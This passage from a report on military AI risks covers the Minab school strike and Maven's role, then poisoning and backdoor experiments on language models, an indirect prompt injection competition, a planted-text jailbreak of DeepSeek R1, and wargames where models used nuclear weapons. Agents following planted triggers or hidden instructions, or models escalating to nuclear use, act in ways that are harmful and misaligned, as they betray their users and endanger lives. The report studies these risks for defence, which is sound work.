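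In the invented missile launcher example, a false claim spread because staff left out the doubts about it, whereas in the Minab case a true correction did not spread. A link between the two systems would have made the strike less likely.

CNN's three sources said Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for more targets in the final stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Staff had too little time to update every record, so they started with "high-tier" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most direct threat to American forces. Many low-tier records, including the one for the Minab site, remained out of date, some by ten years.

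Both of the military's target databases, the older MIDB and the newer MARS, displayed clear alerts that staff had to update the information before using it. Senior commanders went ahead anyway, for reasons of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives the same account of CNN's report and adds that the alerts were built into the platform for developing targets. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check which commanders saw the alerts or whether any alert named this particular site.

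The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have caught the mistake. Bloomberg's sources said that the teams that work to limit civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody on it checked the Minab site before the strike. Ten people working 12 hours each and dividing the first day's 1,000 targets equally would have had about seven minutes per target, while one person working 12 hours would have had 43 seconds.

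The old record then entered Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's account, says Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. The system had cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier wars to minutes. Some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much, and Kalinin reports that some expected it to detect old or contradictory intelligence by itself. They took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that a person or system had checked the intelligence.

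A person apparently made the final decision to attack. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the decision. But there is no public record of who approved the target, what evidence that person saw or how long the review lasted.

The missiles seem to have gone where their operators sent them. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) cites an analysis of video and satellite images by the investigative group Bellingcat, which identified an American Tomahawk cruise missile in the area. Bloomberg and the UN investigators count two missiles, while a legal analysis by Just Security describes at least three strikes. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures in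 the IRGC compound. One would expect that pattern if the target list still treated the school as part of the base.

### Conflicting accounts of the target

Published accounts differ on what the US military thought the building was. One source in a March Washington Post article, also carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the United States had confused the two. A third said there was initially "some confusion on why it was on the target list". CNN reported the same month that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

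The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran gave another explanation in September. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that the United States had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

The reason for the strike matters for judging the role of AI. A factory or an ordinary IRGC building is a fixed, low-tier target that could stay in a database for years and be added to a target list automatically. A senior commander is an urgent target, and intelligence about one person's movements usually comes from recent sources. If a commander was the main reason for the strike, Maven's recommendation and the neglected low-tier records may have mattered less. Both explanations could be true if the commander was supposed to be in a building that the database still listed as military. Outsiders cannot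 settle the question without the Pentagon's findings.

Some commentators have suggested that the attack on the school was deliberate. The AI Realist newsletter describes this as one of two competing hypotheses raised by Al Jazeera's investigation, and argues for the other, that stale data caused a targeting failure. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by a blast next door. This does not mean that the attackers knew the building was a school, and the mission accused the United States of recklessness about the risk that it was.

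### The death toll and the investigations

Early counts of the dead were generally higher than later ones. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, give a minimum of 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 members of staff. Other published figures include:

| Source of the count | People killed |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in a March report (KSL) | At least 168 children and 14 teachers |
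| Asser Institute, March | At least 175 |
| Information received by the UN, July (EconoTimes) | At least 168 |
| UN mission, September (EconoTimes) | 157, including 123 children |
| Iranian state media, in a September report (Gulf News) | 168, most of them children |
| Amnesty International | 156, including over 120 children |
| Airwars, updated in October | At least 157 |

The figure of 157 has the best public support. Airwars identified victims by name and reconstructed their family trees, which reduces the risk of counting someone twice. This figure is a minimum, so the true number could be higher.

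The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission wrote that American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and were reckless about it. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

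The database alerts that CNN described would support part of this finding, because they warned commanders that some of their records were unreliable. Alone, they would not prove that anyone suspected the building was a school. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The US government rejects the report altogether. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the State Department gave the findings no credibility, and a White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

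The Pentagon's own inquiry has moved slowly. Preliminary findings reached the press in March, but by early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, according to the Associated Press (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress on 13 July. Three days later, CNN's sources said that military leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, Egypt Independent, 2026). Such a review would be the obvious way to find out which record was wrong and who had relied on it.

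On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked for the inquiry's release date by the 26th. Bloomberg reported two days later that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, and the Pentagon had not announced a date. Most of what is known about Maven's role therefore comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or to defend it.

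### Would the strike have happened without AI?

There is a strong case that people and bad data caused the strike. The target record was wrong long before Maven recommended the site, and no machine had made the original mistake. Satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the base for almost ten years. An analyst noticed the change, but the organisation had no working process for adding that observation to the target database. The databases displayed the right warning, and commanders chose to proceed. The Pentagon had cut the specialists whose job was to look for civilians.

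heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an account along these lines, in which no language model was responsible. The fault lay in an old database entry that then passed through a very fast, software-supported process without enough human review. Palantir likewise says that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Palantir has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the known sequence of events is consistent with it.

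The Belgrade bombing strengthens the argument, since several rounds of human review missed that mistake too, with no AI involved. A force using paper lists in 2026 could have made the Minab mistake if it had relied on the same records. The large number of targets does not prove that AI was needed, because a big enough staff can prepare a long list.

But the argument shows only that this kind of error can happen without AI, not that this strike would have happened on this day without it. CNN's account suggests one way speed could have mattered. Staff updated the high-tier records first and had not reached the low-tier ones when the war began. A force that could prepare only 200 targets for the first day would probably have chosen mostly high-tier ones. The strike on the school might then have happened later, after someone had looked at a new photograph, or not at all. This difference would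 disappear if a larger staff had prepared all 1,000 targets by hand, although more people would have handled the files.

Trust in Maven could also have made a difference. If officers skipped a check because they thought the system had already done it, the system changed what people did even though it worked as designed. That would be a form of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it. It would also be an interaction failure, since Palantir says that finding bad intelligence was not its job, while some users assumed that Maven would do it. However, "some" staff is vague, and the officers who approved the Minab site may not have been among them. Commanders who overrode explicit warnings in two databases might also have ignored doubts from any source.

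On the public evidence, outdated data was the main cause, and the decision to use unverified records was the main human failure. Maven probably helped the error pass through the targeting process faster and with less scrutiny, but nobody has shown that the school would have survived without it. The evidence that general-purpose AI contributed is even weaker. Claude was part of Maven at the time, but none of these accounts describes it proposing the school as a target or writing a summary that misled the person who approved the strike.

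The strike fits the definition of a cascading failure, because a wrong intelligence record passed into targeting and someone acted on it. It also shows how little a final approval adds when the approver relies on the same record as everyone else. The values of t, s and a in the formula above could all have been high, and the approver would still have missed the error if nothing in the file showed that the building was a school.

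### More AI checking

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest a similar approach, in which software could compare proposed targets with public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person.

A check of this kind might well have saved the school. It would have used evidence from outside the target database, as a second check should, and software can compare thousands of records without getting tired. Even a simple program could have found the analyst's 2019 note if someone had connected the two systems. An AI model that only reread the old record would be much less useful, because that record consistently described an IRGC facility.

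The check would also make human review more manageable. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites, and that the software flags 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It would produce 108 flags, nine of them correct. Reviewing the flagged targets at half an hour each would take 54 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. The software would miss one civilian site, so staff would still need to check a sample of the unflagged targets.

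But 99 of the 108 flags would be false alarms. After dismissing ten in a row, a tired officer may dismiss the eleventh without looking, especially if superiors are asking for more targets. Commanders had already overridden warnings about old records before Minab. More warnings would not change that unless somebody also had the time and authority to act on them.

A firmer rule would keep any target with an expired record off the list until a named person had compared the record with recent imagery. Commanders could still make exceptions in an emergency, but they would have to sign for each target separately. The rule would delay some legitimate strikes, which is a serious drawback when enemy launchers are moving. It would cause much less delay for fixed buildings, because staff can check them in advance.

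Restoring the civilian-harm teams would also help. Their members look for schools and hospitals, while most targeting staff look for things to strike, so they are more likely to notice errors that targeting staff miss. If Central Command's team went back from one person to ten, it still could not review every target on a day like 28 February, but it could review the 108 flagged targets in the example in less than a working day.

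The case for more AI checking also needs better evidence than there is now. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths after the military adopted Maven does not show that the system caused it, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But the lack of evidence for better accuracy is a good reason to test the new checks on known schools, hospitals and out-of-date records before relying on them. Otherwise, Central Command could assume that the software has looked for a problem when it has not, as some of its staff reportedly did with Maven.

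## Deliberate attacks on shared models and data

Accidental faults occur more or less at random, so they rarely coincide with a battle. But an attacker can look for a weakness that most systems share, keep it secret, and exploit it during an offensive. A very low error rate in ordinary use therefore gives little protection against an enemy.

Suppose a vehicle detector fails on one image in a million because of an unusual pattern, and an army examines 10,000 images a day. The failure would occur by chance about once every 100 days, usually on an image that did not matter. A test on 10,000 random images would have a 99 percent chance of missing it. But an enemy who knew the pattern could put it on every vehicle in a column, and the detector would then fail far more often than once in a million images.

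Sharing a model also gives attackers reason to search much harder for a weakness in it. An attacker who wants to disrupt ten functions that run on unrelated programs has to find ten weaknesses, but if all ten functions run on one model, a single weakness may be enough. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that attackers can usually pick the worst-defended target and wait until it is weakest. But waiting can be risky, because someone else may find the weakness first, and a state that saves one for a war may discover that it no longer works.

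### How attackers can reach a model

An attacker's earliest opportunity is the training data, much of which developers collect from the public internet, where almost anyone can publish. An attacker who plants documents there may be able to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Every function that uses the model then has the same backdoor. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) singles out training on internet data as a problem for this reason.

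An attacker can also alter a model's inputs without changing the model itself. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network gives the example of altered drone imagery that disguises a mobile missile launcher. A false input affects only the systems that receive it, but the same technique may work on any system that uses the model.

Agents can also be attacked through the documents they read. A language model receives its user's instructions and these documents both as text, so an agent may obey a sentence in an email as if its user had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the agent can search files and edit databases, such an attack could make it leak a document or change a record.

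Finally, an attacker can go through a supplier, such as the company that labels the data, hosts the model or writes the software around it. The supplier's customers might then install a tampered product as a routine update.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is easier to detect because the model's test scores fall. They describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek used the text to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. A state could do much more than this researcher, who was working alone.

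### The argument for separate military models

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models. The argument starts from traceability, a standard requirement for military and safety-critical systems. A product is traceable if its developer can document every part and every stage of manufacture, so that a buyer can check for tampering.

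Commercial developers cannot do this for a large language model, because they train it on web pages from unknown sources. Many people also label data or rate the model's answers, and any of them could introduce a weakness. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that further training on military data does not solve the problem, because attackers may be able to bypass whatever protections it adds. They conclude that it may be impossible to secure these models well enough for military use, and that "it may be necessary to insulate" military systems from them.

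Personal data is also a concern. Commercial models are trained on information about millions of civilians, and an enemy may be able to extract some of it by querying a model and use it for surveillance or targeting.

The traceability argument is Khlaaf and colleagues' strongest, because it does not depend on how often attacks succeed. A buyer who cannot trace a model's training data cannot rule out a backdoor, even if nobody has planted one. A separate military model might not solve this, because it would need an enormous amount of text to learn language, and much of that would probably still come from the public internet. Its developers could, however, choose and record their sources more carefully. Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a military-only model would also make mistakes and could still reveal its training data.

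### Experiments with poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 72 models, trained for the study, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, while 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. When Khlaaf and colleagues wrote, researchers generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because even 0.1 percent of their data is a vast amount of text.

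The backdoor made the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Staff would notice this quickly, but it could still do harm in the middle of an operation. In a separate test, more training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not show that an attacker could make a leading model do something as complicated as stealing data.

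Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour by poisoning 0.1 percent of the models' initial training data and then using only clean data to turn them into agents that could operate a computer. When an agent encountered a trigger, it sometimes issued a command that would have run the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that might already be on the target's computers, such as a company name in a file path.

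| Model size (parameters) | Success with ordinary text | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages count a request as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. An average chance of about 8 percent per try could produce the 92.7 percent, so that figure does not mean that the agent nearly always obeyed the attacker. An 8 percent chance is still serious for a tool that thousands of people use every day.

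The amount of poison was also large, equivalent to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500, the success rate with the rare string fell to 1.4 percent, compared with 20 percent in a comparable run. They ran the smaller test only once, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of harmless requests. Before later training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, and a clean model scored 58.3 percent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar result for medical models, in which replacing 0.001 percent of the training data with misinformation led to more harmful answers without consistently changing scores on standard tests.

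An attacker still has to get the documents past the developers' filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with comments on public web pages. It estimated that planted comments could reach about 0.13 percent of the documents in a typical web-based training set, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one such set.

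They then poisoned small models to favour one company over a rival. The largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After further training on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Larger models generally kept less of the bias, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor.

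This may be because later training covers many general questions, which could weaken a bias, but never includes the trigger, so nothing corrects the backdoor. If so, an armed force should worry less about a general slant in an enemy's favour than about a model that behaves well until a certain phrase appears in its input. But all the models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody knows whether either trend continues at that scale.

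Backdoors are difficult to find and remove. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on the problem. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call large language models a "security crisis". They write that investigators can look for anomalies in a model's parameters or search for the trigger itself. The first method works poorly on large models, and the second requires a lot of computing power. For language models, searching for the trigger is infeasible because they can receive so many different texts. Even when investigators find a backdoor, they cannot reliably remove all of it without damaging the model.

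*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training text to destroy hidden patterns before the model learns them. This may work better against strange triggers than against plausible false claims. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, it removed the less natural kinds of poison, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

### Experiments with hidden instructions

The best evidence on indirect prompt injection comes from a public competition that the British and American government AI institutes helped run. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final answer to the user.

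Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. Developers have also replaced these models since. But attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 200 would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

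The competition also showed that models from different companies can share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the others. The attacks succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on one of the weaker models, Alibaba's Qwen3, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

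Even with the Pentagon's policy of using eight vendors, an enemy who finds a way past the best-defended model may be able to use the same attack against several others. But the results suggest that some commercial models are much more secure than others, since attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the worst model as against the best.

### Closed networks, better defences and varied behaviour

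Supporters of military AI can reply that the most sensitive systems run on classified networks, where an enemy cannot simply open an account and experiment. A network with no outside connection would also stop some attacks, such as the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where the command fetched a program from the internet.

A backdoor from the original training data would enter a classified network with the model, and it would need no outside connection if it only changed the model's answers. Intelligence staff also have to bring material onto the network that the enemy has written or can influence, such as intercepted messages and captured documents. Lohn notes that classified networks have more protections against data leaving than against data entering.

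Much military AI, including GenAI.mil, is not on these networks. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026) points out that the portal's rapid growth gives attackers more accounts, connections and stored files to exploit. The article is an opinion piece and does not report a major breach.

AI also strengthens cyber defence. It can find weaknesses in software, rewrite insecure code and help small organisations that cannot afford a team of security experts. Lohn thinks defenders may gain more than attackers from extra speed, because attackers already move fast while defenders are often slow to install patches. If many functions depend on one model, defenders can also concentrate their best people on protecting it.

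Lohn reviewed dozens of arguments about cyber conflict and found no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence. For shared weaknesses, much depends on whether the defenders' tools use the same model they are meant to protect, because the same trick might then work on both. Faster repairs to ordinary software would not remove a backdoor from the model.

Another response is to tell a model to vary its behaviour. Lohn suggests that this could reduce shared weaknesses in AI-written code, because an attacker could not assume that every program had the same flaw. It would be easy to try, but in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, even programs from different models and tools shared mistakes. The instruction also would not remove any backdoor in the model.

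Variation among agents can help an attacker who needs to deceive only one of them. Suppose a hidden instruction has a 50 percent chance of deceiving an agent, and agents in three functions read it. If the agents behave identically, it deceives either all three or none. If their responses are independent, the chance of deceiving all three falls from 50 to 12.5 percent, but the chance of deceiving at least one rises from 50 to 87.5 percent.

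### What the defender loses

If an enemy tampers with a program that only detects vehicles in satellite images, so that it overlooks a certain type of launcher, analysts lose some of their warning and commanders may make bad decisions. But intercepted messages and fuel movements could still reveal the launchers. The cyber-defence team's tools still work normally, so the team can search the network for signs of a break-in. Once analysts suspect the detector, they can check the original images by eye or with another program.

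If the enemy tampered with a general-purpose model that serves intelligence, logistics and cyber defence, the model's summaries could leave out reports of the launchers. The logistics assistant could dismiss the unusual fuel movements, and the cyber-defence assistant could close the alerts that might have exposed the attack. The defender would then lose both the original warning and two ways of noticing that it was missing.

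Investigators may also be unable to trust the model they would normally use to search network records, compare reports and find out what had changed. They would then have to recheck its earlier work, including any code it wrote. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional case in which a developer discovers, after nine months, that its coding model has been inserting subtle flaws. Its customers cannot tell which code is safe and have to rewrite years of software.

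The extra work can grow much faster than the number of functions. Suppose each function has produced 1,000 AI outputs a day for 90 days. If only the vehicle detector is suspect, staff can use a trustworthy model to help check its 90,000 outputs at one minute each, which takes 1,500 hours. If the general-purpose model is suspect, they have to check 270,000 outputs from three functions without its help. At five minutes each, that takes 22,500 hours, which is 15 times as long for three times as many outputs.

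The example with three functions assumes a more sophisticated attack than any of these experiments demonstrated. Hu and colleagues' backdoor produced one fixed command, which would be useless to an attacker in a function where the model could not run commands. An attacker who wanted a different deception in each function might need several backdoors, or one that could adapt to its surroundings.

But a simpler attack, using a backdoor that affected only cyber defence, could still disrupt intelligence and logistics. If investigators found the backdoor, they could not be sure that the model had no others, and commanders might stop using the model for all three. An enemy might achieve the same result with a convincing but false claim to have poisoned the model.

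## Escalation between rival forces that both use AI

Rival forces can harm each other by accident if each side's systems respond sensibly to the other's but the exchange grows beyond what either side wanted. This interaction failure between opponents differs from tampering with a shared model, in which an enemy intends harm.

Suppose two countries use software to decide how many aircraft to keep ready for take-off. Country A keeps 20 percent more ready than Country B, because its bases are farther from the border. Country B matches A's number. If B readies ten aircraft for an exercise, A readies 12, B goes up to 12, and A goes up to about 14. After ten rounds A has 62 aircraft ready, and after twenty it has 383.

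If force A answers each of force B's aircraft with *a* of its own, and B answers each of A's with *b*, every round multiplies the numbers by *a* × *b*. The numbers shrink if this product is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. If *a* were 1.2 and *b* were 0.8, for example, the product would be 0.96 and both sides would gradually stand down. Whether A's rule is safe therefore depends on B's rule, and A cannot test for this because B keeps its rule secret.

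The speed of the updates determines whether people can step in. A reaches 62 aircraft in ten days if officers update the numbers once a day, but in ten minutes if software updates them every minute.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets provide a real case with unusually good records. On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. These figures come from the official summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

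Two US regulators traced the fall to one large sale. An investor wanted to protect a share portfolio by selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule is reasonable on an ordinary day, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

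That afternoon, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds. They began passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the finding that in 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The resales raised trading volume, and the program's rule was to sell faster as volume rose. At 9 percent, 27,000 traded contracts would lead the program to sell about 2,400 more in the next minute. Other traders spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the cheap futures and selling shares.

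CME, which ran the futures exchange, objected that the investor's contracts made up less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was selling them. This weakens the case against the seller but fits well with an interaction failure, in which no participant has to be big enough to cause the outcome alone.

The market also had ways to stop trading. The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators could demand everyone's records.

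No authority over both sides can suspend a military crisis the way an exchange can pause trading, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed the way a trade can be cancelled. A hotline between leaders is the nearest equivalent to a trading pause, but both sides have to agree to stop, and each may fear that the other will use the pause to prepare an attack. Low prices also help a market correct itself by attracting buyers, whereas losses in a military crisis are more likely to bring retaliation.

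### Flash war

A "flash war" is a conflict that escalates as quickly as the 2010 flash crash. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, did much to spread the term, though it is unclear who first used it. In a Foreign Policy article that his research institute CNAS (2018) excerpted, Scharre pointed out that regulators use circuit breakers to halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, and that battlefields have nothing similar.

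Scharre's main concern was weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. With decision-support systems such as Maven, a commander approves each strike, so a round of action and reaction takes minutes or hours instead of fractions of a second. A flash war would require both sides to remove people from most rounds, which they might do for fear of being slower. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly.

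*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) adds a reason why speed could be dangerous even if nobody makes a mistake. Deterrence requires both a threat and a promise not to punish an opponent who backs down. That promise means little if software carries out the threat too fast for anyone to halt it, or if the opponent merely suspects that it would.

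### How conventional AI could affect a nuclear decision

The United States and China have both affirmed that humans should control nuclear launches. But AI in conventional forces could still affect what leaders believe and how much time they have to decide.

Wrong warning data could start an escalation. In 1979 a training tape produced a false report of a Soviet attack. A language model could raise a similar false alarm when processing conventional intelligence, for example by counting two reports about one missile unit as two units. A rival could also plant false information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes recent Chinese war games on how to "break intelligence", in which each side's AI tries to distort the information the other side's AI receives.

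Even accurate data can lead to a wrong assessment of intent. Suppose one country uses AI to search satellite images for its rival's mobile missiles. The rival moves them out of their bases so that a surprise attack cannot destroy them. The first country's software classifies this movement as preparation for a launch and reports a higher risk of attack. The first country then searches harder, which gives the rival more reason to keep moving its missiles.

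Attacks on command networks could cause further escalation. If a network helps an army find a thousand targets a day, its enemy has a strong reason to attack it, but the same network may also carry nuclear orders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's plan for a joint command network relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and includes integrating nuclear command and communications. An enemy might attack such a network only to slow air strikes, but the country under attack would see its nuclear communications failing and might suspect a nuclear strike was coming. The plan does not show how far the Pentagon has connected nuclear communications to the joint network, and separate backup links would reduce the danger.

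Finally, leaders could have less time to check a warning and choose a response. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, and argues that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut it to less than ten. Satellites that detect the heat of a launch would still give early warning, so countries without them would lose the most time.

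Shortening the window for responding to a warning reduces the time to think by a larger percentage. If it takes six minutes to check the warning and brief a leader, a 20-minute window leaves 14 minutes for the decision, but an eight-minute window leaves two. Cutting the window by 60 percent therefore cuts the time to think by 86 percent.

This sequence is plausible, but it comes from reasoning about how the systems work. No known crisis has followed it from beginning to end.

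### The first simulations

Researchers cannot experiment on real crises, so they have tested language models in games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which eight imaginary countries, all run by the same model, acted over 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times.

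The researchers scored every action in the game: minus 2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. Scores rose at first for every model, and none showed a statistically significant fall over the whole game. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons about 7 percent of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions, and Claude 2 and the safety-trained GPT-4 never did.

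Escalation in this study could happen without fighting. In the runs that began peacefully, GPT-4 had an average escalation score of 9.8 but took no violent actions. All five models are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied that users can control much of this behaviour. They repeated the peaceful scenario with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Instructing the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent.

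Both remedies are easy to apply, but escalation scores still rose over the 14 days. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A government that thought the instruction made its AI adviser too cautious might remove it, especially in a crisis.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people, which neither of the studies above did. In a wargame, 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts advised the US president during an imagined crisis near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only ten and the newer GPT-4o on nine.

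The models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use an AI weapon for automated targeting. The models made more aggressive choices when the researchers had them first write out a discussion among the team. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts.

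The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", with very little disagreement. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the team members as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A staff would therefore have learned very little from using such a model to predict how a particular group of foreign leaders would behave.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match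 the announcement. Chance made some actions more extreme than the player had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, or 20 of the 21. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic attack or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
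|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear move. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

The rules probably explain much of this. In every turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained ground, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made a concession lost ground unless its opponent conceded as much. Concessions were therefore usually a losing move, though Payne finds their absence puzzling. People might also have used nuclear weapons under these rules, but Payne had no human players for comparison. The 95 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of what the same models would recommend in a real crisis.

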